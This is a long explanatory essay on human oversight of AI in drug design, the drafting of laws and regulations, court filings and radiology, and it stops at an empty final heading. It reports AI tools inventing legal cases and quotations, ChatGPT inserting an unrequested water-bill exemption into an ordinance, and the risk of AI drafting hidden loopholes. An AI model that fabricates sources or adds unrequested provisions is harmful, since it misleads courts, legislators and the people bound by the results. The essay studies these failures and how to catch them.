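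An AI that could predict such harms from a molecule's structure would be very useful, especially for rejecting dangerous drugs before anyone took them. It would be harder to trust when it reported no danger. Researchers could learn how reliable it was only by comparing its past predictions with what happened to patients. The more original a proposed drug is, the less that record would reveal about it, because a drug that acts on a new target may behave unlike any drug in the record. Rentosertib, for example, acts on TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before AI proposed it, according to the drug's lead investigator.

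How much of this uncertainty is acceptable depends on the disease. Someone with pulmonary fibrosis may reasonably accept a small risk of cancer in 20 years. A 30-year-old with psoriasis, who might take a pill for decades, has more reason to refuse that risk.

### What regulators ask about AI

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, applies when a company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not when it uses AI to discover drugs. It recommends that the company first state which question the model helps to answer and what role the model plays. The company should then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it should plan tests of the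 model that match the risk, carry them out, document the results and judge whether the model is good enough for that use.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after taking it and which must stay under observation. The FDA treats this as high-risk, because the decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone.

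The European Medicines Agency reasons similarly in its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines. It considers the risk from AI in drug discovery generally low, since a poor proposal mostly costs the company money. For late-stage trials, it wants companies to fix and document a model before they use it on the data used to test the drug, so that nobody can adjust the model to make the drug look good. In 2022 the agency also endorsed a method that uses a model's predictions to make a comparison between randomised groups more precise.

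Both agencies ask little about how an AI designed a molecule and much more about any AI used to evaluate it. This makes sense as long as the trial is independent of the AI that designed the drug. If the same company's models also chose the surrogate endpoint and simulated the placebo group, one mistaken assumption about the disease could affect both the drug's design and its trial.

### Medicines that nobody fully understands

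A good trial can justify using a drug even if nobody can explain how it works. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter gives the example of metformin, which millions of people have taken for diabetes over some 70 years. Researchers still don't fully understand its mechanism, but they know it helps because people tested it, in a long process that went from herbal medicine to animal studies and clinical trials.

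Carter worries that AI systems will make discoveries in terms that people cannot follow, and argues that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". That seems too strong for medicines, given the example of metformin. Doctors need to know what to give, to whom, at what dose and with what risks, and they can learn much of that from trials without a theory of how the drug works. An AI could propose a molecule for reasons no chemist can follow, and a trial could still show that patients who took it lived longer. North Carolina's demand that engineers be able to reproduce an AI's output themselves would make little sense for medicines, because even chemists who design a drug by hand can't tell from the design whether it will help.

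An explanation is still useful, because a trial tests only what its researchers chose to test. Cruwys wanted to know why rentosertib added nothing to the existing drugs. If researchers knew why, they might predict which patients should take it alone and which other drugs would interfere with it. Otherwise they have to test each combination separately, and ten drugs can form 45 pairs.

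## Laws and regulations drafted by AI

A trial can show whether rentosertib works because patients, doctors and regulators agree that easier breathing is good. People seldom agree that much about what a law should do, and no experiment can show whether commuters or taxpayers should get their way over the footbridge toll. AI systems can still draft the toll bill in seconds, and some governments have begun using them to draft laws.

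### A city ordinance written with ChatGPT

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, wanted to stop the water department from charging people to replace stolen meters. His prompt to ChatGPT, given in Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, was a single sentence requesting a municipal law to that effect. ChatGPT returned eight articles and a rationale, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The council passed the bill unanimously in October. Rosário did not reveal ChatGPT's role until the mayor had signed it, and Associated Press' *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023) reports that none of his 35 colleagues had known.

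ChatGPT's draft exempted owners from paying their water bills until the department replaced the meter. Rosário had not requested this exemption, but he thought it was a good idea and kept it. A decision about public money thus originated with ChatGPT, and one councillor approved it without objection from the rest.

The Associated Press reports that Rosário did not change the text at all. But according to Global Voices, a length limit cut off the first draft, and he noticed only when the council's drafting office told him. He then had ChatGPT write the rest. The office had caught a missing ending, which is one of the easiest faults to find in a document.

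Rosário kept quiet before the vote because he thought it would be unfair to residents if the council rejected a good bill just because AI wrote it, The Independent reports. He also said that councillors often copy laws from other cities and that ChatGPT does something similar. But a law copied from another city has been in force there, so a councillor can ask that city how it worked.

Few parliaments officially use AI to draft laws. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of 115 parliaments and chambers in which 3 per cent used AI to draft bills or manage amendments and 27 per cent planned to. Actual use may be higher, because members can use ChatGPT privately, as Rosário did.

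### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI on its whole body of law. In April 2025 it announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would regularly suggest updates to laws and speed up legislation by up to 70 per cent. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write in *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* (Schneier on Security) that it is too early to tell how much of the plan is hype.

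A government white paper followed in January 2026. Its main idea is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws connected to the courts and public services. The twin would simulate how a change in the law affects the economy and society. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, it would also find gaps and conflicts in the law and draft new laws for people to review. The white paper puts clarity and coherence ahead of speed, a more cautious aim than the 70 per cent speed-up in the original announcement.

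The white paper treats AI as an assistant and keeps humans as the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision", according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The protection this provides depends on which points the government considers critical. If ministers approve only the final text, the AI may already have chosen which laws to change and which options to show them.

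In January 2026 the government was still developing the system. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that the government had updated 90 per cent of federal legislation, but the minister presented this as groundwork for the AI system, so it isn't evidence of what AI drafting can do. In September the Cabinet began using 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). In November it approved a strategy to have AI agents support half of government operations, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports. The government does not seem to have named a law that the system drafted, or to have published how often officials reject its suggestions, so outsiders can't yet tell whether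 human oversight there is more than a formality.

### The US Department of Transportation

In the United States, Congress gives government agencies the power to write detailed regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to draft its regulations, which cover matters such as aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. At a demonstration in December, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues "We want good enough" and said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

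ProPublica relied on the department's records and on interviews with six employees, and the department did not respond to its request for comment. There is good evidence that the plan existed, but less evidence of how far the department has carried it out. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

During the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like the notice an agency publishes when it proposes a rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule. Anyone who works with such notices would see that at once, but a safety limit that is slightly too lax or a conflict with an old statute is much harder to spot. The presenter expected the staff to catch such errors. Meanwhile, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers.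 *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) finds that the administration is working against itself by cutting the federal workforce while trying to rewrite large numbers of rules.

Other agencies seem to use AI more modestly. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* relays a report that several agencies use or test AI in rulemaking, mainly to sort through public comments on proposed rules.

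### What a program can check in a bill

Suppose an AI drafts a bill that pays $3,000 a year to everyone who earns less than $30,000. A program can confirm that every cross-reference points to an existing clause and that the bill uses each defined term consistently. It can also calculate how much people would end up with at every level of earnings. Someone who earns $29,999 would end up with $32,999. Someone who earns $30,001 would get no benefit, so a $2 raise would leave the first person $2,998 worse off.

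A drafter who wants to avoid this can write a requirement for the program to check. If b(x) is the benefit for someone who earns x, the total x + b(x) must never fall as x rises. The bill fails this test at $30,000. It would pass if the benefit shrank by 30 cents for every dollar earned above $30,000, because the total between $30,000 and $40,000 would then be

x + 3,000 − 0.3(x − 30,000) = 0.7x + 12,000,

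which rises by 70 cents with every extra dollar.

| Earnings | Total with the sudden cut-off | Total with the gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $29,999 | $32,999 | $32,999 |
| $30,001 | $30,001 | $33,001 |
| $35,000 | $35,000 | $36,500 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The gradual reduction costs more than the sudden cut-off. If a million people have earnings spread evenly between $30,000 and $40,000, they will receive $1,500 each on average, or $1.5 billion a year in total. The legislature could save that money by starting the reduction at $20,000 and ending the benefit at $30,000, but someone who earns $25,000 would then get only $1,500. Or it could keep the sudden cut-off, which is cheap and easy to explain, and accept that some people will lose money by earning more.

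A program can list these options and calculate what each would cost. The choice between them depends on how much the legislature cares about people on $25,000, people on $35,000 and taxpayers, so no option is correct in the way the totals in the table are. Even if an AI could predict which option most voters would pick, legislators would still have to decide whether to follow the majority or protect the people that option would leave worse off.

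Programs are especially useful when several laws interact. Suppose that, over the same range of earnings, a housing benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar and income tax takes 25 cents. With the 30 cents from the new bill, a person loses $1.05 for every additional dollar they earn. Three committees could each approve a sensible law without noticing this combined effect. A system like the one the UAE describes could detect it before the vote.

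A program may be able to find a conflict in a law without being able to resolve it. The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, offered subsidies for insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State", but many states later left the federal government to set up their exchanges. Schneier and Sanders call the phrase a typo that nearly brought down the reforms. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had chosen the wording deliberately, to press states to set up their own exchanges. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the subsidies were available in every state. A program that compared the phrase with the rest of the 900-page law might have flagged the conflict in time for Congress to clarify the wording. Once the law had passed, judges had to work out what Congress intended.

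The effects of a law are harder to check than its text. A new benefit may lead some people to work fewer hours and some landlords to raise their rents. An AI can simulate these effects, but the result depends on its assumptions about how people will behave. The real effects take years to appear, and by then other things have changed too. Such changes can also interfere with randomised trials of policies. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people to see whether they would find more work. Partway through, the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, mostly affecting the comparison group, and researchers could no longer cleanly separate the effects of the two policies on employment.

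### Law as code

The nearest thing law has to formal verification is Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code for each provision next to its text, so that others can compare the two. Catala follows the usual structure of statutes, a general rule followed by exceptions.

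In the $3,000 benefit example, the general rule sets the income limit at $30,000. One clause raises it to $36,000 for parents, and another lowers it to $25,000 for people in public housing. A parent in public housing who earns $28,000 qualifies under the first clause but not the second. If the bill gives neither clause priority, the Catala program reports a conflict when it processes such a case instead of returning a result. The legislature can then decide which clause should prevail, which is better than leaving the parent to sue.

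Catala's developers used it to write out the French rules on family benefits and found a mistake in the official calculator. They also proved that the core of the compiler translates Catala programs correctly. But as with Lean, the proof doesn't cover the translation from ordinary language into Catala. If the lawyer and the programmer both take "income" to mean yearly income when the statute means monthly income, the program will calculate the wrong benefit.

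Legislators also use some vague words deliberately. The bill might let officials waive the limit "in cases of serious hardship". A programmer who needs a precise test could define serious hardship as a fall in earnings of at least 40 per cent within three months, but this would exclude a woman whose earnings fell by 35 per cent in the month her house burned down. The legislature may have chosen the phrase because nobody could list every such case in advance. Or its members may have agreed that hardship should count but found no majority for any definition. In that case, a more precise text would settle an argument they had deliberately left open.

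Code can still handle the rest of such a law. An official decides whether the case counts as hardship and enters "yes" or "no", and the program calculates the payment. An AI could also make that decision, perhaps more consistently than officials in different offices. But the legislature gave this discretion to officials, who have to explain a refusal to the applicant in person, so the legislature would have to decide whether it wants an AI to exercise that discretion. The legislature could also pass the code itself as law. This would avoid the risk of errors in translating the law into code, but legislators would be voting on a text few of them can read.

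### Drafting help and hidden clauses

Schneier and Sanders are fairly relaxed about AI drafting itself. Legislators have always relied on staff, interns and lobbyists to write for them, and those people make mistakes too. AI can help a legislator find ways to solve a problem, as it did for Rosário, and can work through bodies of law that no one has time to read. Ohio began using AI to revise its regulations in 2020, and Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, claims that it helped remove 2.2 million unnecessary words. A program is well suited to finding duplicate passages and references to abolished offices, but deciding whether a safety rule is unnecessary is a question of policy, even if the rule is old and badly written.

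AI will probably not make legislation much faster, because amending a bill and bargaining over it usually take far longer than drafting it. The Department of Transportation might save more time, since its staff can take months or years to write and revise a complex regulation, but presumably they spend much of that time working out what the rule should be.

Schneier and Sanders are more worried that AI could make it easy to write thousands of special cases into a single bill. These could make the $3,000 benefit fairer by adjusting it for local rents or the cost of a disability, but they would also give whoever directs the drafting many more places to hide a favour. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such small loopholes "microlegislation".

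In the benefit bill, the definition of income might leave out "distributions from trusts established before 1990". Someone with $20,000 in wages and $500,000 a year from a pre-1990 family trust would then receive the $3,000. The exclusion looks like a technicality, and the bill would still pass every check described so far, because the cross-references work and nobody loses by earning higher wages.

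A lobbyist could ask for that clause, but an AI could also produce it without being asked, perhaps because similar wording is common in older tax laws. Rosário noticed the free water because his bill had only eight articles, but the sponsor of a bill with a thousand definitions might well miss the trusts.

AI can help with this too. A program could apply the draft to anonymised tax records and list the people who gain most relative to their total income, or compare the draft with the sponsor's instructions and mark everything that goes beyond them. Once the program has marked the trust clause, a legislator can see the problem in a minute. These checks work less well for clauses whose effect depends on how judges will read them, and they can't show that the draft contains no other harmful clauses.

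Disclosure would make the search easier. Schneier and Sanders approve of how Rosário used ChatGPT but think he should have told his colleagues before they voted. His fear of prejudice was reasonable, and the text would have had the same effect whoever wrote it. But councillors who believe a colleague wrote a bill will assume he had a reason for each provision. If Rosário had published his one-sentence instruction with the bill, they could have seen that the free water was an addition and asked what it would cost.

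### Does somebody have to understand a law?

Even a faultless AI drafter would leave some people uneasy, because they care about *legitimacy*, the right of lawmakers to expect obedience. A commentary on the UAE's plans published by Mondaq describes human lawmakers as the "source of legitimacy". One can set out the argument like this:

1. A law binds people because those entitled to make it have adopted it.
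2. They can adopt a law only if they understand it.
3. So a law drafted by AI binds people only if some person understands it.

One objection is that legislators already vote on bills they have not read. Few members of a parliament read every page of a long budget bill, yet almost everyone still accepts that the taxes in it are binding.

If anything, this objection supports the claim that laws bind because the right people adopted them, since an unread budget binds people because a majority voted for it. Even a vote on an unread text records who supported the law, which is a reason to keep the vote even if an opponent considers it an empty ceremony that an AI might as well skip. Voters can remove a legislator who supported a bad law whether or not she read it, and her successors can repeal it.

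Adoption may also not be enough to make a law legitimate. The UAE has no direct elections of legislators, so many people would say that its laws have a weaker moral claim to obedience than those of a democracy, even when the government follows its constitution exactly. Others think that the quality of the law matters. Bar-Siman-Tov summarises an argument by Araszkiewicz and Florczak-Wątor that using AI in drafting makes lawmaking *more* legitimate, because it reduces ambiguities and inconsistencies. Clear laws are fairer to the people who have to follow them, but even a clear bill imposes no duties until it is adopted.

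Legislators pass bills they haven't read, which is a serious problem for the claim that adopting a law requires understanding it. If every legislator had to understand every clause, much existing law would be void. Defenders of the claim can reply that somebody understood each part. For example, a committee member might have known what the pension clauses did and an official might have known why the fishing quota changed, and the other legislators trusted them. This reply is good, but it might not apply to a bill drafted by AI, which could be new in containing clauses that nobody has ever thought about.

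They can also reply that voting on unread bills is a bad habit and that AI should not make it worse. That seems right as well, but it treats understanding a bill as a duty legislators owe the public, and a law can bind people even if the legislature neglected that duty. Third, they can compare legislation to a contract. A tenant who signs a lease without reading the small print is bound by it because she had the chance to read it. Legislators who get a bill with a thousand special cases an hour before the vote have no such chance, however diligent they are.

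Before the vote on an AI-drafted law, at least one person who answers for each provision should understand what it does well enough to defend it. A law that falls short of this standard for responsible lawmaking may still be valid. The person can use AI to learn what a provision does, but shouldn't rely only on the system that drafted it, because that system may overlook the same loophole twice.

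Even this standard doesn't require a person to understand each decision an AI makes under a law. A legislature could authorise an AI to set a footbridge toll each morning at between $1 and $3, depending on how crowded the bridge is. Legislators would understand the limits, and commuters would have to pay the toll even if nobody could explain why it was $1.85 that day. The case for delegating decisions in this way gets weaker as the limits get wider. An AI with the power to set "fair charges for all public services" would be deciding who pays for the state, which is much of what people elect legislators to do.

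Congress can pass a statute without giving reasons, but the law requires US agencies to give reasons for their regulations. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that an agency must generally publish a proposal, accept public comments and justify its final rule in detail. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they often examine the justification closely for errors of fact or logic. The Department of Transportation, for example, has to explain why it chose a particular limit for pipeline pressure. If Gemini chose the limit, officials could also have Gemini write the explanation. They would then be defending in court a justification that may have had nothing to do with how Gemini chose the limit.

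Two rulings from 2026 suggest how judges may respond, although both concerned grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. They then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers by calling them mere "context". In May, the court rejected this argument because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. It also found the cancellations unconstitutional.

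In September another federal judge, Christopher Cooper, paused a Department of Health and Human Services policy that limited grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to programmes teaching only abstinence. According to The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies on Teen Pregnancy*, the department's notices cited studies that seemed either not to exist or not to support its claims, which Cooper called a hallmark of AI-generated citations. He did not need to establish whether a person or AI had written them, because the department had offered no evidence for applying the policy to everyone, and he thought the groups challenging it would probably show that it was arbitrary and capricious.

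## Court filings and medical scans: how well human reviewers catch AI errors

Invented sources like those the health department seems to have cited also turn up in court filings, where the rules already require a human check. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy, whoever or whatever wrote it, and judges can punish mistakes. Court records therefore show whether people carry out a check that is compulsory and usually quick, but not how often the check fails, because nobody knows how many errors get through. Medical studies can measure the failure rate better because researchers can test doctors on scans whose correct reading the researchers already know.

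### Looking up a citation

In July 2026 a federal court in Michigan was considering a detained immigrant's request for release on bond. The US government's brief relied on a 2018 appeal ruling, *Taylor v. Hott*, and cited a volume and page for it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reprints Judge Hala Jarbou's account. The court found a commercial arbitration case on that page. It then searched for a *Taylor v. Hott* ruling from that appeals court, and for the words the brief had quoted, and found neither. Jarbou concluded that AI had probably invented the case.

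Anyone with access to a legal database can make such a search in a few minutes. Other errors take longer to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that of 3,609 AI errors in US court cases analysed by LawDistrict, 53 per cent were citations of cases that don't exist, 20 per cent were false quotations and 26 per cent misrepresented real cases. To find a misrepresented case, somebody has to read the ruling and understand what it decided.

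Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer can't tell from a citation's appearance whether it is wrong.

### The count of cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used list of these errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they handed in copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their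 firm $5,000.

By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of the American cases, 885 involve people without a lawyer and 587 involve lawyers. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

The growth may be levelling off. The list had 1,174 cases in late March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), and 1,455 on 17 May. It grew by about five and a half cases a day between those dates and by five a day from then until October. Such a small change means little, because the figures depend on when people reported cases to Charlotin as well as on when judges decided them.

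Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest, in an Oregon case, was about $110,000. These sums can include the other side's legal costs. Vaquill also counts 116 entries that record a professional sanction. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she had cited four invented cases and then made false statements to a judge about where they came from. Courts often say that lawyers who admit a mistake at once can expect a lighter penalty.

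### Why the count is not an error rate

The failure rate of the human check is the number of AI-assisted filings with an error divided by the number of all AI-assisted filings, and nobody knows either number. If lawyers and litigants had made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, 2,184 with errors would be about 2 per cent of the total, but if they had made two million, it would be about 0.1 per cent.

The list misses many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three likely reasons: many errors go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those they notice, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom reach the databases Charlotin can search. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands may have escaped notice. But Charlotin also includes some cases in which nobody confirmed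 that AI was involved. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, also combines suspected and confirmed cases in its British total, which reached 100 in October.

The rise in the count is also hard to interpret. More lawyers use AI each year and more judges look for its mistakes, so the count could grow even while the average lawyer becomes more careful.

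Someone could measure the rate by checking every citation in a few thousand randomly chosen filings. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, cites a similar examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The 300 may not be typical of all submissions, but the result shows that several experts can miss an error that any one of them could have found with a search.

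Cao thinks lawyers, unlike conference reviewers, keep checking because courts punish those who don't. Penalties probably do make many lawyers check, but Cao gives no figure, and Charlotin's list shows that hundreds didn't, years after *Mata* made the danger well known.

### Errors that several people missed

Some of these errors got past more than one person whose job was to catch them. In a California dispute over a Labrador called Kyra, one side's lawyer cited two cases that an AI had invented. The Los Angeles Times reports that the opposing firm didn't notice, repeated the citations in its own filings and put them in a draft order, which a judge signed. In Georgia, the plaintiffs' lawyer drafted an order that relied on at least one invented case, and a trial judge signed it. An appeals court found the error, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake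 legal citations*.

Each person in such a chain can assume that somebody else has checked the work. A Mississippi case shows that a second signature may add little protection. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that both sides filed invented citations, and that two of the four lawyers had signed filings without reviewing them. The judge called the case an example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

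Other lawyers arranged a check but had an AI do it. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never looked up the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 didn't exist. He kept filing false citations after the court warned him, so the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven false or distorted quotations in it.

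These lawyers could have used a program that checks each citation against a database of real cases. Charlotin has built one. With such a program, people would not need to search for invented cases by hand, though somebody would still have to decide whether the real cases support the argument.

Judges have made the same mistakes in their own orders. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. An appeals court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, attributed to the law four phrases it doesn't contain, and cited statements from four people who "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight", explaining that a clerk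 had used the AI tool Perplexity for an early draft, which his office had published by mistake without its usual review.

That explains the errors in the first order but not in the second. The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days, and Wingate's court issued a corrected version. It still cited a case that doesn't exist. In October 2026 the appeals court gave the lawsuit to another judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma judge has also admitted that an order he drafted with ChatGPT's help cited two invented cases.

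Most of these errors were found because an opponent, a reporter or a higher court had a reason to check. No opponent reads a law firm's private advice to a client, so an invented case there could go unnoticed for years.

### Radiologists who get wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting the errors themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

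| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the "AI" was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the advice was wrong, although they could see the images themselves and were free to disagree. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it.

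The experiment can't show how many AI errors radiologists miss in hospitals. Its AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, and few hospitals would keep an AI with that error rate. If errors are rarer in hospitals, radiologists will see fewer of them but may be less prepared for each one. The radiologists in the experiment also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. These are too few readings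 to prove that AI errors don't mislead experts, and the mammogram experiment suggests they do, but experience helped in both experiments.

Warning reviewers that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from accepting its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after such a warning. A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to how closely they checked. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when trainee radiologists changed their confidence but not their rating, they said it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. They may have felt surer without looking at the image any more closely.

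### Sweden's screening trial

In these experiments, readers saw the AI's answer before deciding. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists two other ways to use AI in screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram. The AI can replace one of the radiologists and give an independent reading, or it can sort the mammograms by risk before anyone reads them.

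Sweden's MASAI trial tested sorting mammograms by risk. Researchers randomly assigned women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's score and marks available to them. This greatly reduced the number of readings, and radiologists found at least as many cancers as with the usual method. To check whether fewer readings had let some cancers through, the researchers also counted those diagnosed between screenings and found no increase in the AI group.

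The trial is consistent with the mammogram experiment. The Swedish radiologists could also see what the AI had marked, and some may have made mistakes by following it, so the trial doesn't show that they resist bad advice. But the AI was mainly used to decide how much human attention each image got, and a person still looked at every one. The trial compared this whole arrangement with the one it would replace, on real patients and with the errors the AI actually made, so the results would have shown if the combination missed more cancers.

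Hospitals can't assume that the result will hold for a different AI or for women with a different risk of cancer. Sorting images by risk may also change how radiologists judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a pile of high-risk images contains more cancers than usual, which may unconsciously change how suspicious an image must look before a radiologist flags it.

Organizations that set up human checks can apply lessons from both studies. A hospital can have radiologists record their own rating before they see the AI's, so that a wrong suggestion can't influence their first reading, although this gives up some of the time the AI would save. It can also test its reviewers during routine work, as airports do when they insert pictures of fake weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. A law firm could add an invented case to one draft in fifty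 and count how often its lawyers find it, provided that someone removes it before the brief goes to court. The firm would then know how often its lawyers miss invented cases, which nobody can calculate from Charlotin's list.

### How a reviewer can make the result worse

People usually worry that a reviewer will accept wrong outputs, but a reviewer can also reject correct ones. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by radiology societies from several countries, mentions both tendencies and calls the second algorithmic aversion.

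In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists both rejected correct answers and failed to fix wrong ones. The supposed AI was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70 per cent. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, the least experienced radiologists kept the right answer on about 22 of the 28 and corrected about 2 of the 12 errors. Their total was about 25 out of 40, fewer than the 28 they would have got by copying the machine every time. The most experienced kept about 23 and corrected between 5 and 6, for a total of 28 or 29, about the same as the machine alone.

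Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers. The final accuracy is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c,

so the review improves on the AI only if

(1 − p)c > ps.

As the AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who catches every error but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the right answers will lower the overall accuracy, because in every 100 cases she corrects one answer and spoils almost two.

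This probably explains part of a well-known result from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people alone had beaten the AI, working with it tended to help them further. Pairs also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

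The experiments date from before 2024, so they are weak evidence of how much better or worse than their users today's systems would perform. But as AI overtakes people at more kinds of decisions, more human reviews will resemble the cases in which human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

Accuracy can be the wrong measure of human review. If a radiologist orders ten unnecessary follow-up scans and finds one cancer the AI had missed, she has made ten mistakes and corrected one, but most patients would still want her to do it. A hospital therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each cancer found before it can judge whether the review helps.

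Reviewers are also much less likely to overturn a correct answer when they check a fact than when they give a second opinion. The Michigan court looked up page 387 and found a case about arbitration, so it could be fairly sure the government's citation was wrong. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a faint shadow has only her own reading to go on, and perhaps a biopsy result some days later. Reviewers of very accurate systems will probably do less harm if they have to find a fact that contradicts the output before they overrule it.

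### Losing the skill to check

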